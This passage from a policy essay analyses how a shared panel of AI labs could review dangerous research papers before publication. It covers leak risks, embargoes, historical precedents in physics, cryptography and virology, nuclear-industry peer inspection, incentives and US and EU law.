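for example $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and $f(3)$. Two points determine the line, and it crosses the vertical axis at $s$. One point is compatible with every possible key. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that one point reveals nothing at all about $s$.)

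If the panel, the submitting lab and a university each hold a share, any two can open the paper, and the lab can't block a review by refusing. With a 5% yearly chance that a thief gets any given share, the chance of losing at least two is

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95)+(0.05)^3\approx 0.7\%.$$

The improvement from 5% to 0.7% depends on the three keyholders failing independently. If they all keep their shares in the same brand of password manager, one flaw in it could expose all three. Splitting the key also doesn't protect a paper already open on a reviewer's screen.

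**Marked copies** can help identify a leaker. If the staff choose ten places in a paper and write two harmless versions of each, they can make $2^{10}=1{,}024$ different copies. If a marked copy leaks, they can tell whose it was, though somebody else may have stolen it from that reader. Two readers can compare copies to find the differences, and an AI model can reword the whole paper in seconds. Marks also can't trace spoken hints. Marking probably deters careless readers more than determined ones.

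The staff can easily hide titles within the panel by giving each paper a random code name and telling a candidate only the field and the hours required. Hiding the fact that a lab has submitted a paper is harder, because a burst of traffic between the lab and the panel may reveal it. Each lab could send an encrypted file of the same size every week, whether or not it had a paper to submit. Five labs would send 260 files a year, at most 60 of which would contain manuscripts. The public could still learn from yearly totals whether the labs were using the panel, but not when a particular paper arrived.

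No single measure prevents both leaks by readers and theft from the store. For most papers, an encrypted store with separate access to each manuscript and deletion after 60 days seems sufficient. The six most dangerous could be read in reading rooms, and limiting the rooms to those six would cut the number of trips from 180 to 18. Even then, nobody should expect a small panel to withstand a top-priority operation by a major intelligence agency. If a paper is valuable enough to attract one, the lab may have to involve its government's security services and accept that they will learn what the paper contains.

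### How long an embargo can hold

The companies and volunteers who distribute Linux, a free operating system, share unpublished flaws on a private mailing list. Its rules limit the embargo to 14 days, with fewer than seven preferred. Everyone on the list therefore knows that a flaw will soon be public, and the software makers have a firm deadline for fixing it. Without a deadline, a flaw can stay open much longer, as Mozilla's did for 335 days.

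If the risk of a leak depends on time as well as on the number of readers, the leak formula gives a lower risk when a result is held for less time. Suppose each of 21 readers has a 0.1% chance of leaking a result each week. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 4% over two weeks (42 reader-weeks) and 42% over six months (546 reader-weeks).

A short embargo does not guarantee secrecy. The lattice review lasted 14 days, and rumours were circulating by the ninth. A short embargo also suits only problems that people can fix quickly. A software company might patch its product in a week, but water companies would need much longer to install the patch at every plant. For a longer embargo, the panel should limit how many people know the full details. Lab A could tell the software's makers which flaws to repair without showing them how its AI system found the flaws, and give water companies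 only instructions for protecting themselves.

A paper is withheld with no end date, so the risk of a leak keeps growing. With three readers and the same weekly risk, the chance of a leak within five years is about 54%. Another researcher may well have found the method by then. Withholding a paper therefore often amounts to a long delay, and defenders should use that time to prepare as if the paper will eventually appear.

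### How much risk the panel adds

A manuscript is at some risk even before the lab submits it. The Washington Post reported in October 2026 that Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup, had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's internal systems. As Tangermann summarizes the report, Cathedral said the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours. Anthropic responded that the agents had reached only a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, after days of failed attempts elsewhere. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the weaknesses.

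Neither list includes unpublished research, so the incident doesn't show that an outsider could have stolen a manuscript. But meeting transcripts and workplace messages often contain the substance of a paper long before anyone writes it up. If one of the world's richest AI companies could not keep a startup out, a nonprofit with a handful of staff should not assume it could.

If a paper has a chance $L$ of leaking through the lab and $R$ of leaking through the panel, the combined chance is $1-(1-L)(1-R)$. With three readers at 1% each, $R$ is about 3%. If hundreds of employees can open the draft and $L$ is 20%, the review raises the total to about 22%, a small increase to accept for a second opinion. If the lab has confined the paper to a few people and $L$ is 1%, the review raises the total to about 4%. The panel therefore increases the risk proportionally more for the papers labs guard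 most closely than for those they handle casually.

The panel also collects dangerous papers from five labs in one place. A thief inside Lab A would have to search thousands of documents to find the one on water plants, but the panel's triage list would identify that paper and the most dangerous papers from the other four labs. Reviewers should go to Lab A to read any paper it already guards closely.

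## Voluntary review in physics, cryptography and biology

Every safeguard described so far depends on labs sending their manuscripts to the panel, which they can refuse. Scientists in other fields have faced similar requests. American physicists did not publish their uranium research during the Second World War, many cryptographers showed their papers to an intelligence agency from the early 1980s, and two teams of virologists held back their work on bird flu for several months in 2012.

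### Szilard's failed appeal

In 1935 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had taken refuge in England, was worried about nuclear chain reactions, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more. He proposed that researchers share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that leading British physicists thought a chain reaction wouldn't work and found secrecy alien to science. They also suspected Szilard of wanting money because he had patented his ideas.

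News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939 and made the danger more plausible. Szilard, who had moved there, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took caution to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

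Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was studying fission, on February 2. He said only that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to think they were in a race.

By mid-March the Columbia and Paris groups had both found that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to *Physical Review*, but Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to accept a majority vote and ask the editor to delay publication. Before Szilard could cable Paris, the French published their result. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

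On March 31 Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of Joliot's colleagues, cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, as did a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that it could work but went along with it.

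Joliot refused to join the secrecy pact. His group believed in open science, expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and needed published discoveries to win funding. It could hardly believe that everyone would obey an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as it knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Copies passed around four countries would probably reach Germany anyway. The secret also seemed to be out already, because an American news release had wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

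French physicists then published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

One refusal had been enough to defeat the plan. Five AI labs that had all found the same dangerous method would have a similar problem. If each had a 90% chance of keeping quiet, independently of the others, the chance that all five did so would be $0.9^5\approx 59\%$.

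### Breit's committee

Szilard went on persuading people one at a time. In February 1940 he finished a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked *Physical Review* not to print it. Mitchell, the publications manager, agreed by letter to keep the manuscript in her office until he released it. The government's uranium committee met that April and offered only an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

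Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, made the same request. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave up on it in favor of deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American measurement might have changed the course of the war.

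Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee to make such decisions routine. He did so at a meeting of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history by Henry Smyth, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The resulting committee covered every field of military interest. Breit chaired its uranium section, whose members included Pegram, Jesse Beams, Lyman Briggs, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner.

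Journal editors sent Breit any paper they were unsure about. He usually mailed it to the other members for their opinions and then told the editor their decision. The members approved harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish the secret research.

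The wider committee secured the cooperation of 237 journals within a year, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*. Neither Smyth nor Weart gives a total for the uranium papers. Smyth praised the scientists' complete cooperation but noted that the number of papers soon fell almost to zero because most physicists had gone into war work. So Breit's committee had to hold back only a few authors for a few months.

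Breit relied on personal trust. He wrote to Fermi, Wigner, Urey and others without waiting for anyone to clear them officially (Weart, 1975, *Gregory Breit*, notes of a telephone interview). Prejudice against Szilard kept him off the list, although he had campaigned for secrecy longer than anyone. Somebody in a high position also feared that Hans Bethe, another refugee physicist, was unreliable. Choosing reviewers by reputation was quick, but it let such prejudices decide who took part.

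The system also depended on somebody recognizing a dangerous paper. In June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had made the element neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step towards plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, but the physicists hadn't seen the connection with fission. Louis Turner at Princeton had, and he had just agreed to withhold a paper predicting the remaining steps. An AI lab could make the same mistake with a paper on training methods that its authors think has nothing to do with hacking. It would be safer for the labs to agree to send the panel every paper on certain broad subjects than to let each author decide.

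### What Soviet physicists noticed

The censorship was public knowledge; TIME reported its announcement and noted that *Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice. By 1942 technical journals were up to 50% thinner, according to TIME's *Hush Hushed*.

That year Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet fission expert, searched foreign journals for recent work on the subject and found none. He concluded that the Americans, British and Germans must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. The Linda Hall Library tells this story in a short biography of Flyorov.

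The Soviet Union had other clues besides Flyorov's letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, write that Soviet intelligence uncovered the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. Published research had also helped. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, cited recent papers, mostly published abroad, to argue that a chain reaction was possible.

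The silence revealed that other countries took fission seriously, but not the figure for carbon or the route to plutonium, so keeping quiet was probably still worth it. AI labs would find it harder to hide a gap in their publications, because anyone can have a model read every new paper and report when a company stops writing about a subject. A panel should therefore withhold individual papers and let harmless work on the same subject appear.

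### The cryptographers and the NSA

Cryptographers began to clash with the US government in the 1970s, when university researchers started inventing powerful new codes. The NSA feared that foreign governments would use them or learn how to attack American ones. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently on his own initiative, wrote to an engineering society to warn that papers at a coming symposium might break arms export law (Wallerstein, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, 1982). The symposium went ahead and the government took no action.

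In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented, or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no justification and withdrew the order that June, after protests.

To avoid more of these fights, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at the NSA's request. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. The group considered making review compulsory but decided that researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. The members had no security clearances and also felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary.

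Under the plan they recommended, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain any requested changes as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could still ignore the result.

Davida was the only member to vote against the plan. He thought basic research was too hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. The NSA could also cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

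By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two, and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93% of the papers it received (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). At those rates, a hazard panel would object to about three or four of its 60 manuscripts a year, which would give authors little reason to avoid submitting their work.

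The plan also delayed authors very little, because the NSA read papers while the journals were reviewing them. MIT already sent the agency its cryptography papers when it sent them to other experts for comment. The NSA disliked this timing, since a paper could circulate before the agency had finished reading it. It worried most about a "blockbuster" paper getting out, and expected the danger to grow as more companies took up cryptography.

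Government funders tried to give the review more force. The National Science Foundation approved a grant to the cryptographer Leonard Adleman on condition that he hold back any potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same wording in a grant to Ronald Rivest, and the two sides negotiated a different version.

A 1989 dispute showed how easily one person could get around an NSA restriction on a paper. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, had written a paper on fast, cheap encryption and given copies to several colleagues for comment. Xerox didn't publish it. One of the reviewers, troubled by the restriction, passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. Merkle said he disagreed with Gilmore's action, but nobody took legal action.

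There are conflicting accounts of why Xerox held the paper back. Gilmore (1989), who released it in the post *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, wrote that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of the company. Xerox said the agency had asked it not to publish, but called its decision a business matter unrelated to any pressure. The NSA had no record of reviewing the paper, which Xerox had submitted to the government to get an export licence for a program, so the case may never have gone through the voluntary system. It still shows that a reviewer may leak a paper on principle, which the precautions against theft and bribery would do little to prevent.

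The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found that the voluntary procedure was still in effect. The NSA had asked for only a few changes since 1980, and academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. The procedure then appears to have gradually fallen out of use as the field outgrew it. In 1982 it covered a few dozen researchers, who mostly worked with one another and together published fewer than 100 papers a year. Later researchers worked in many countries and could put a paper online the day they finished it.

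### The H5N1 papers

The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to advise it on biological research that others could misuse. The board had more than 20 members in 2011, mostly scientists from outside the government. It rarely reviewed individual papers, though in 2005 it supported publishing work on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus.

In the autumn of 2011, the government asked the board to read two papers on the H5N1 ferret experiments. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted the other to *Nature*. The NIH had helped pay for both.

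In December the board unanimously advised the authors and journals to publish the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding, but the journals delayed publication. *Science* wanted the government to create a way to give the missing details to researchers who needed them, for example to look for the same mutations in wild birds. Officials never found a workable way to do this, partly because of export controls. A hazard panel would have the same problem if it told Lab A to cut the working attack from its paper but had no lawful way to send it to the people who protect water plants.

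In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu researchers and public health officials, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The biosecurity board met again behind closed doors at the end of March to consider revised versions. It now voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. The revisions had made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air did not die, and the members had heard more about how the mutations could help track the virus. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

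Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained to the NIH in April that the agenda and the choice of speakers had biased the March meeting towards publication. NIH officials defended the meeting. The new evidence could have persuaded members on its merits, but the NIH was poorly placed to dispel the suspicion of bias because it had funded the research and also ran the board. A hazard panel's own staff should choose the speakers and invite at least one expert with no stake in the work to argue for withholding it.

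The board has never had the power to stop a journal from publishing a paper. The Dutch government had some power to block publication, and it made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised manuscript abroad. The board has had more influence on general policy. Federal rules for risky pathogen research, issued in May 2024, drew on its recommendations, but a year later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules.

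### Why scientists complied, and whether AI labs would

| Case | Shared threat | Gate for papers | Trust in the reviewers | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, 1939 | War was close, but many doubted a bomb was possible | Journals in several countries | Low in Paris | Lost credit and funding |
| Physics, 1940 | Germany was conquering Europe | Editors of US journals | High among colleagues | Small once authors joined war work |
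| Cryptography | The NSA could not fully explain its fears | A few dozen authors | Mixed | Small, since journals were reviewing too |
| H5N1 | Scientists disagreed about whether publication raised the risk | Two journals | Damaged by the dispute over the March meeting | Several months |
| AI labs | Clear for some attacks, doubtful for most papers | None outside the labs | Low if rivals vote | High in a fast-moving field |

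Physicists probably changed their minds mainly because they faced a shared threat. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". When AI companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they showed similar restraint and kept the methods secret without any panel telling them to. They are less likely to agree about a cheaper way to train models, because one lab may consider it dangerous while another wants to use it in a product. The NSA often could not tell authors why it was worried, but a panel's reviewers can show the submitting lab exactly how an attack would work, because the lab already knows what is in its paper.

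**Control over publication** is the hardest part to reproduce. Breit needed only the cooperation of editors, because physicists had few other ways to publish. An AI lab can post a paper on its own website within minutes. But if each of the five labs has someone who approves publications, the panel would have to persuade only five people, far fewer than the editors of 237 journals. These people work for the authors' employer, though, and holding back a paper may disappoint its investors and recruits, whereas an editor who held back a uranium paper lost only one article. This arrangement would also not cover universities, start-ups and labs in countries that had not joined.

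Labs already keep some of their research private. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues noted in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that Anthropic said in 2023 it rarely published work on AI capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. They recommended that each lab set up its own review board and store unpublished findings in a private, time-stamped archive. If labs already withhold their most sensitive work, the papers they send to a shared panel will mostly be ones they are eager to release.

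Delay would hurt an AI lab more than it hurt the cryptographers, who were waiting for a journal's decision anyway. The panel could start reading while the lab is still checking the paper for legal and security problems, and promise an answer within two weeks unless a reviewer finds a specific danger. Labs should also get something in return for waiting. Szilard suggested paying young physicists who gave up publication, since they had not yet made their names. A junior AI researcher whose best paper is withheld has the same problem, so the lab could count the paper towards promotion.

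### What AI researchers said in 2019

AI researchers have shown some support for review before publication. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people with papers at two leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They contacted 3,030 researchers, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, including 20% who agreed strongly. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

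The question described serious, informed discussions of a paper's ethical implications under a strong norm or policy at each institution. It did not cover sending the paper to outsiders, including competitors. Respondents also wanted to keep a good deal of openness. Only 22% thought researchers must always share a trained model, but 84% thought they must always share a high-level description of their methods. Such a description may be enough to reveal a dangerous idea, as the title of Anthropic's lattice paper nearly did.

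In the same survey, researchers rated how much they trusted various organizations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations scored above 2, and Partnership on AI scored 1.89. Respondents working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. A panel run by a scientific society might therefore have started with more goodwill than one run by a security agency.

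The survey records views from 2019, before ChatGPT, and its respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. They were supporting a discussion within their own institutions, and much less money depended on a paper's release then.

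## Giving a panel a hold over firms that could ignore it

If five labs can each reach the same dangerous result, signing up four of them to withhold it leaves the fifth free to publish, but it may delay publication. Suppose the labs work independently, each would take five years on average to find the result, and a lab's chance of finding it in the next month stays the same however long it has been looking. The first of the five would then find it after about one year on average. If the other four withhold it, the result stays unpublished until the fifth lab finds it, which takes five years on average. The delay is much shorter if all five are following up the same published idea, because they may then succeed within weeks of one another.

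### The most optimistic lab decides

A lab can mean well and still publish something it shouldn't. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, considered people who care only about the common good, each of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If they all act on their own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because only one of them has to overestimate its benefits. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, started from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner is often whoever most overestimated the item's value.

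Suppose that publishing a certain paper would do harm, and that five labs each estimate its effect with some random error. If the harm is as large as one standard deviation of those errors, each lab has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. The chance that at least one lab publishes is

$$1-(1-0.16)^5\approx 58\%.$$

If the labs voted and obeyed the majority, the chance would fall to 3%. They would also release 97% of papers whose benefits were as large as that harm. If any one lab could veto a paper, only 42% of those papers would appear.

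Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recommended that people in this position give weight to the group's judgment instead of relying only on their own. A hazard panel is one way to do that. The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the philosophers themselves admitted history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a good reason to limit a panel to serious hazards and require it to explain its decisions.

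Another post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the problem is weaker for people who allow for their own fallibility. A lab might notice that no rival has published an obvious result and wonder whether they all thought it dangerous. But the rivals may not have found it, or may be keeping it for a product.

A panel can't do much about a lab that never submits anything. If its members ask an outside lab to withhold a result, they reveal that there is something to find. The 58% figure also assumes that the labs want only what is best for everyone, but a lab that profits from publishing will more readily believe that a paper is safe.

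### What a lab weighs before it submits

A lab that considers only its own interests will submit a manuscript if

$$B+E>D+pL,$$

where $B$ is the benefit of a review, $E$ is the expected penalty for staying out, $D$ is the cost of delay, $p$ is the chance that the review causes a leak, and $L$ is the loss from a leak.

Suppose that delay costs a lab $2 million per manuscript, that review carries a 3% chance (1% for each of three readers) of a leak costing $50 million, and that it brings the lab $1 million in useful advice and public trust. The expected leak loss is $1.5 million, so the total cost is $3.5 million, or $2.5 million after subtracting the benefits. The lab submits only if the expected penalty for skipping review is more than $2.5 million per manuscript, or $30 million a year for a lab with 12 manuscripts a year.

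The penalty has to be higher if the lab might escape it. If the lab has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $5 million per manuscript.

A faster, more secure panel needs a smaller penalty. If it halved the cost of delay and cut the chance of a leak to 1%, the total cost would fall to $1.5 million and the expected penalty would only need to exceed $500,000. Improving speed and security could therefore do more than a large fine to get labs to take part.

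These averages don't reflect the most important papers. If a leak of one especially valuable method would cost the lab $500 million, the expected leak loss at 3% is $15 million, and the penalty has to exceed $16 million. The lab may also fear that the panel will stop its paper. A 10% chance of that happening to a paper worth $20 million to the lab adds $2 million to the cost of submitting. If the penalty is set for ordinary papers, labs could submit only those and withhold the most important ones.

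### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The strongest example of competitors reviewing one another is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the United States. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards, on top of following stricter government rules. The companies that ran the plants founded INPO that December.

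The fullest independent description of INPO comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied the organization as a possible model for oil companies. A typical inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for that one inspection. The peers could not come from the company under inspection.

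INPO inspected each site every two years. An inspection took five to six weeks, including two at the plant. If all 20 people worked 40 hours a week for five weeks, one inspection would take 4,000 hours, nearly twice as many as the illustrative panel works in a year. In 2010, INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, which it raised from the operators according to how many reactors they owned. It matched industry salaries so it could hire people as knowledgeable as those they inspected.

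INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president took the chief executives of all 26 operators into a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of the whole conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

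An operator that ignored its grade could also lose money. The operators jointly owned an insurance company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could read the grades at INPO's office and charged better plants lower premiums. No operator had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would probably have discussed cancelling its cover. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) said that the institute had never needed to suspend a member, but that a suspended operator would have difficulty getting insurance.

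INPO kept its reports confidential, and its members promised not to use what they learned for commercial advantage. But INPO met the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

INPO's influence became clear at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious failings there, including staff asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

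Plants became much safer and more reliable. By INPO's account, the typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and most had none by 2007. Workers' collective exposure to radiation fell to about a seventh of its earlier level. INPO was not solely responsible for these improvements, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience.

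The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and asked whether it could be impartial when the industry paid for it. INPO's inspections also failed to prevent a dangerous lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel.

New companies are less willing to join INPO. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of the nine companies in a federal program for new reactors belonged to INPO's program for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. A former NRC official said that start-ups question anything that doesn't directly help them make money, and haven't yet seen how INPO's advice can make a plant more reliable.

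### Where AI companies differ

Nuclear operators knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. "We sink or swim together," one executive told Claims Journal (2010). Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner may also have to contribute to the damages after a serious accident at any plant. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this made the operators one another's insurers and drove them to create INPO. AI companies have no such arrangement, and a scandal at one may send its customers to another.

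An operator also needs a federal licence to run a reactor, so INPO always had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, whereas a lab needs no licence to publish a paper. The oil spill commission thought self-policing should supplement government oversight, not replace it. It cited a voluntary program, begun in 2004, in which US regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks. The regulators' chairman declared the program a failure in 2008, during the financial crisis.

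INPO's inspectors look for bad practices at nuclear plants with similar designs, and a competitor usually gains little by learning that another company's pumps need repair. An AI reviewer, however, may read a training method worth millions of dollars. The oil spill commission expected the same difficulty with trade secrets in offshore drilling, where companies use more varied technologies and have more secrets to protect.

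A panel gets only one chance to stop a paper, whereas an inspector who misses a fault at a nuclear plant may catch it two years later. The panel could still copy the yearly meeting of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by telling the five labs' chief executives in private which labs had skipped a review. Executives whose labs had skipped one would then have to explain why to the others, whose cooperation they needed.

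### Contracts, conferences, insurers and customers

A membership contract is the easiest source of authority to create. Each lab would promise to submit every paper on certain subjects and wait for a verdict before publishing. The panel could detect most violations because the papers would be public. If it caught 80% of them, a penalty of just over $3.1 million per paper would be enough to deter violations in the earlier example.

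A paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, summarized in IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggests a way to collect such penalties from companies that promise to report risks. Each company pays a deposit and gets it back in instalments as long as it takes part in good faith. For a hazard panel, a deposit of $40 million a year would cover all 12 of a lab's manuscripts. US courts generally won't enforce a sum meant only to punish a breach of contract, so the labs should base the amount on the harm they expect from an unreviewed paper.

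Expulsion would be a poor threat. In the example, a lab loses $2.5 million every time it submits a paper, so it would be better off expelled. The contract should also require a year's notice to leave. Otherwise a lab could resign on the day it finished a paper it didn't want stopped.

Conferences could refuse papers on certain subjects unless the authors had completed a hazard review. This would mostly affect academics, who need conference papers for their careers, and would have little effect on a company that can post its work online. Funders could similarly attach conditions to a university's grant, but the largest labs pay for their own research.

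Insurers have much less power over AI companies than over nuclear operators. A lab can publish without insurance, and nobody knows how to estimate the damage from a paper that thousands of people may read. Suppose a lab paid $40 million a year for liability insurance and got a 10% discount for joining the panel. It would save $4 million, or about $330,000 for each of its 12 manuscripts, far less than the $2.5 million needed.

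A large customer could do more. If Lab A made $100 million a year in profit from a bank and saw a 30% chance of losing that business over unreviewed papers, its expected loss would be $30 million, just about enough to make it submit all 12. But few customers would give up the best available model because its maker had published an unreviewed paper. The most likely to insist on review are banks, hospitals and utilities that would themselves be targets. Several of them could put the same condition in their contracts, although they would need legal advice on competition if they coordinated their demands.

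### Laws about models and laws about papers

Europe, California and New York all have laws on advanced AI, but these laws mainly cover models.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to assess these models' risks, send regulators a report on each model and report serious incidents. The report may describe how the company trained the model. But the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. The code therefore gives nobody the power to review a paper that describes a dangerous training method but comes with no model.

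California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't require them to submit research before publication. Its maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too small in the earlier example, even if the state caught every violation.

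New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and also does not provide for review of papers. All three laws would fail to cover Lab D's $40,000 method for training a small model, because it needs far less computing power than their thresholds.

Under a 1951 US law, the Patent Office can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency decides that disclosing it would harm national security. An order lasts a year, and the government can renew it. More than 5,000 are in force. But the office can't issue an order to a lab that doesn't apply for a patent, and much AI research, such as a mathematical proof, may not be patentable anyway.

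A law that banned publication without the panel's approval would face a much larger obstacle, because US courts presume that government orders to stop someone from publishing, known as prior restraints, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge did block a magazine article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

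Computer code can have the same protection. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that requiring a licence to export encryption code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because programmers use code to express ideas. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the question remained open.

Congress would probably find it easier to defend a law that required labs to submit certain papers two weeks before publication but gave the panel no veto. If the panel found a grave danger in a paper, the government could ask a judge to block its publication. Even this short delay could face a legal challenge, and the law would have to define narrowly which subjects it covers.

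The First Amendment limits the government, not a company's own contracts. Courts have even enforced some promises made to the government. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that required Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to submit his writing for review, and it let the government take his earnings from a book he had published without permission. A lab that signs a membership contract could therefore give the panel more control over its papers than Congress could easily give it.

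### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Competition law limits what rivals can promise one another. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, and judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits and harms. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a joint pause in developing dangerous models could be a useful safety measure and still look like an agreement to restrict output.

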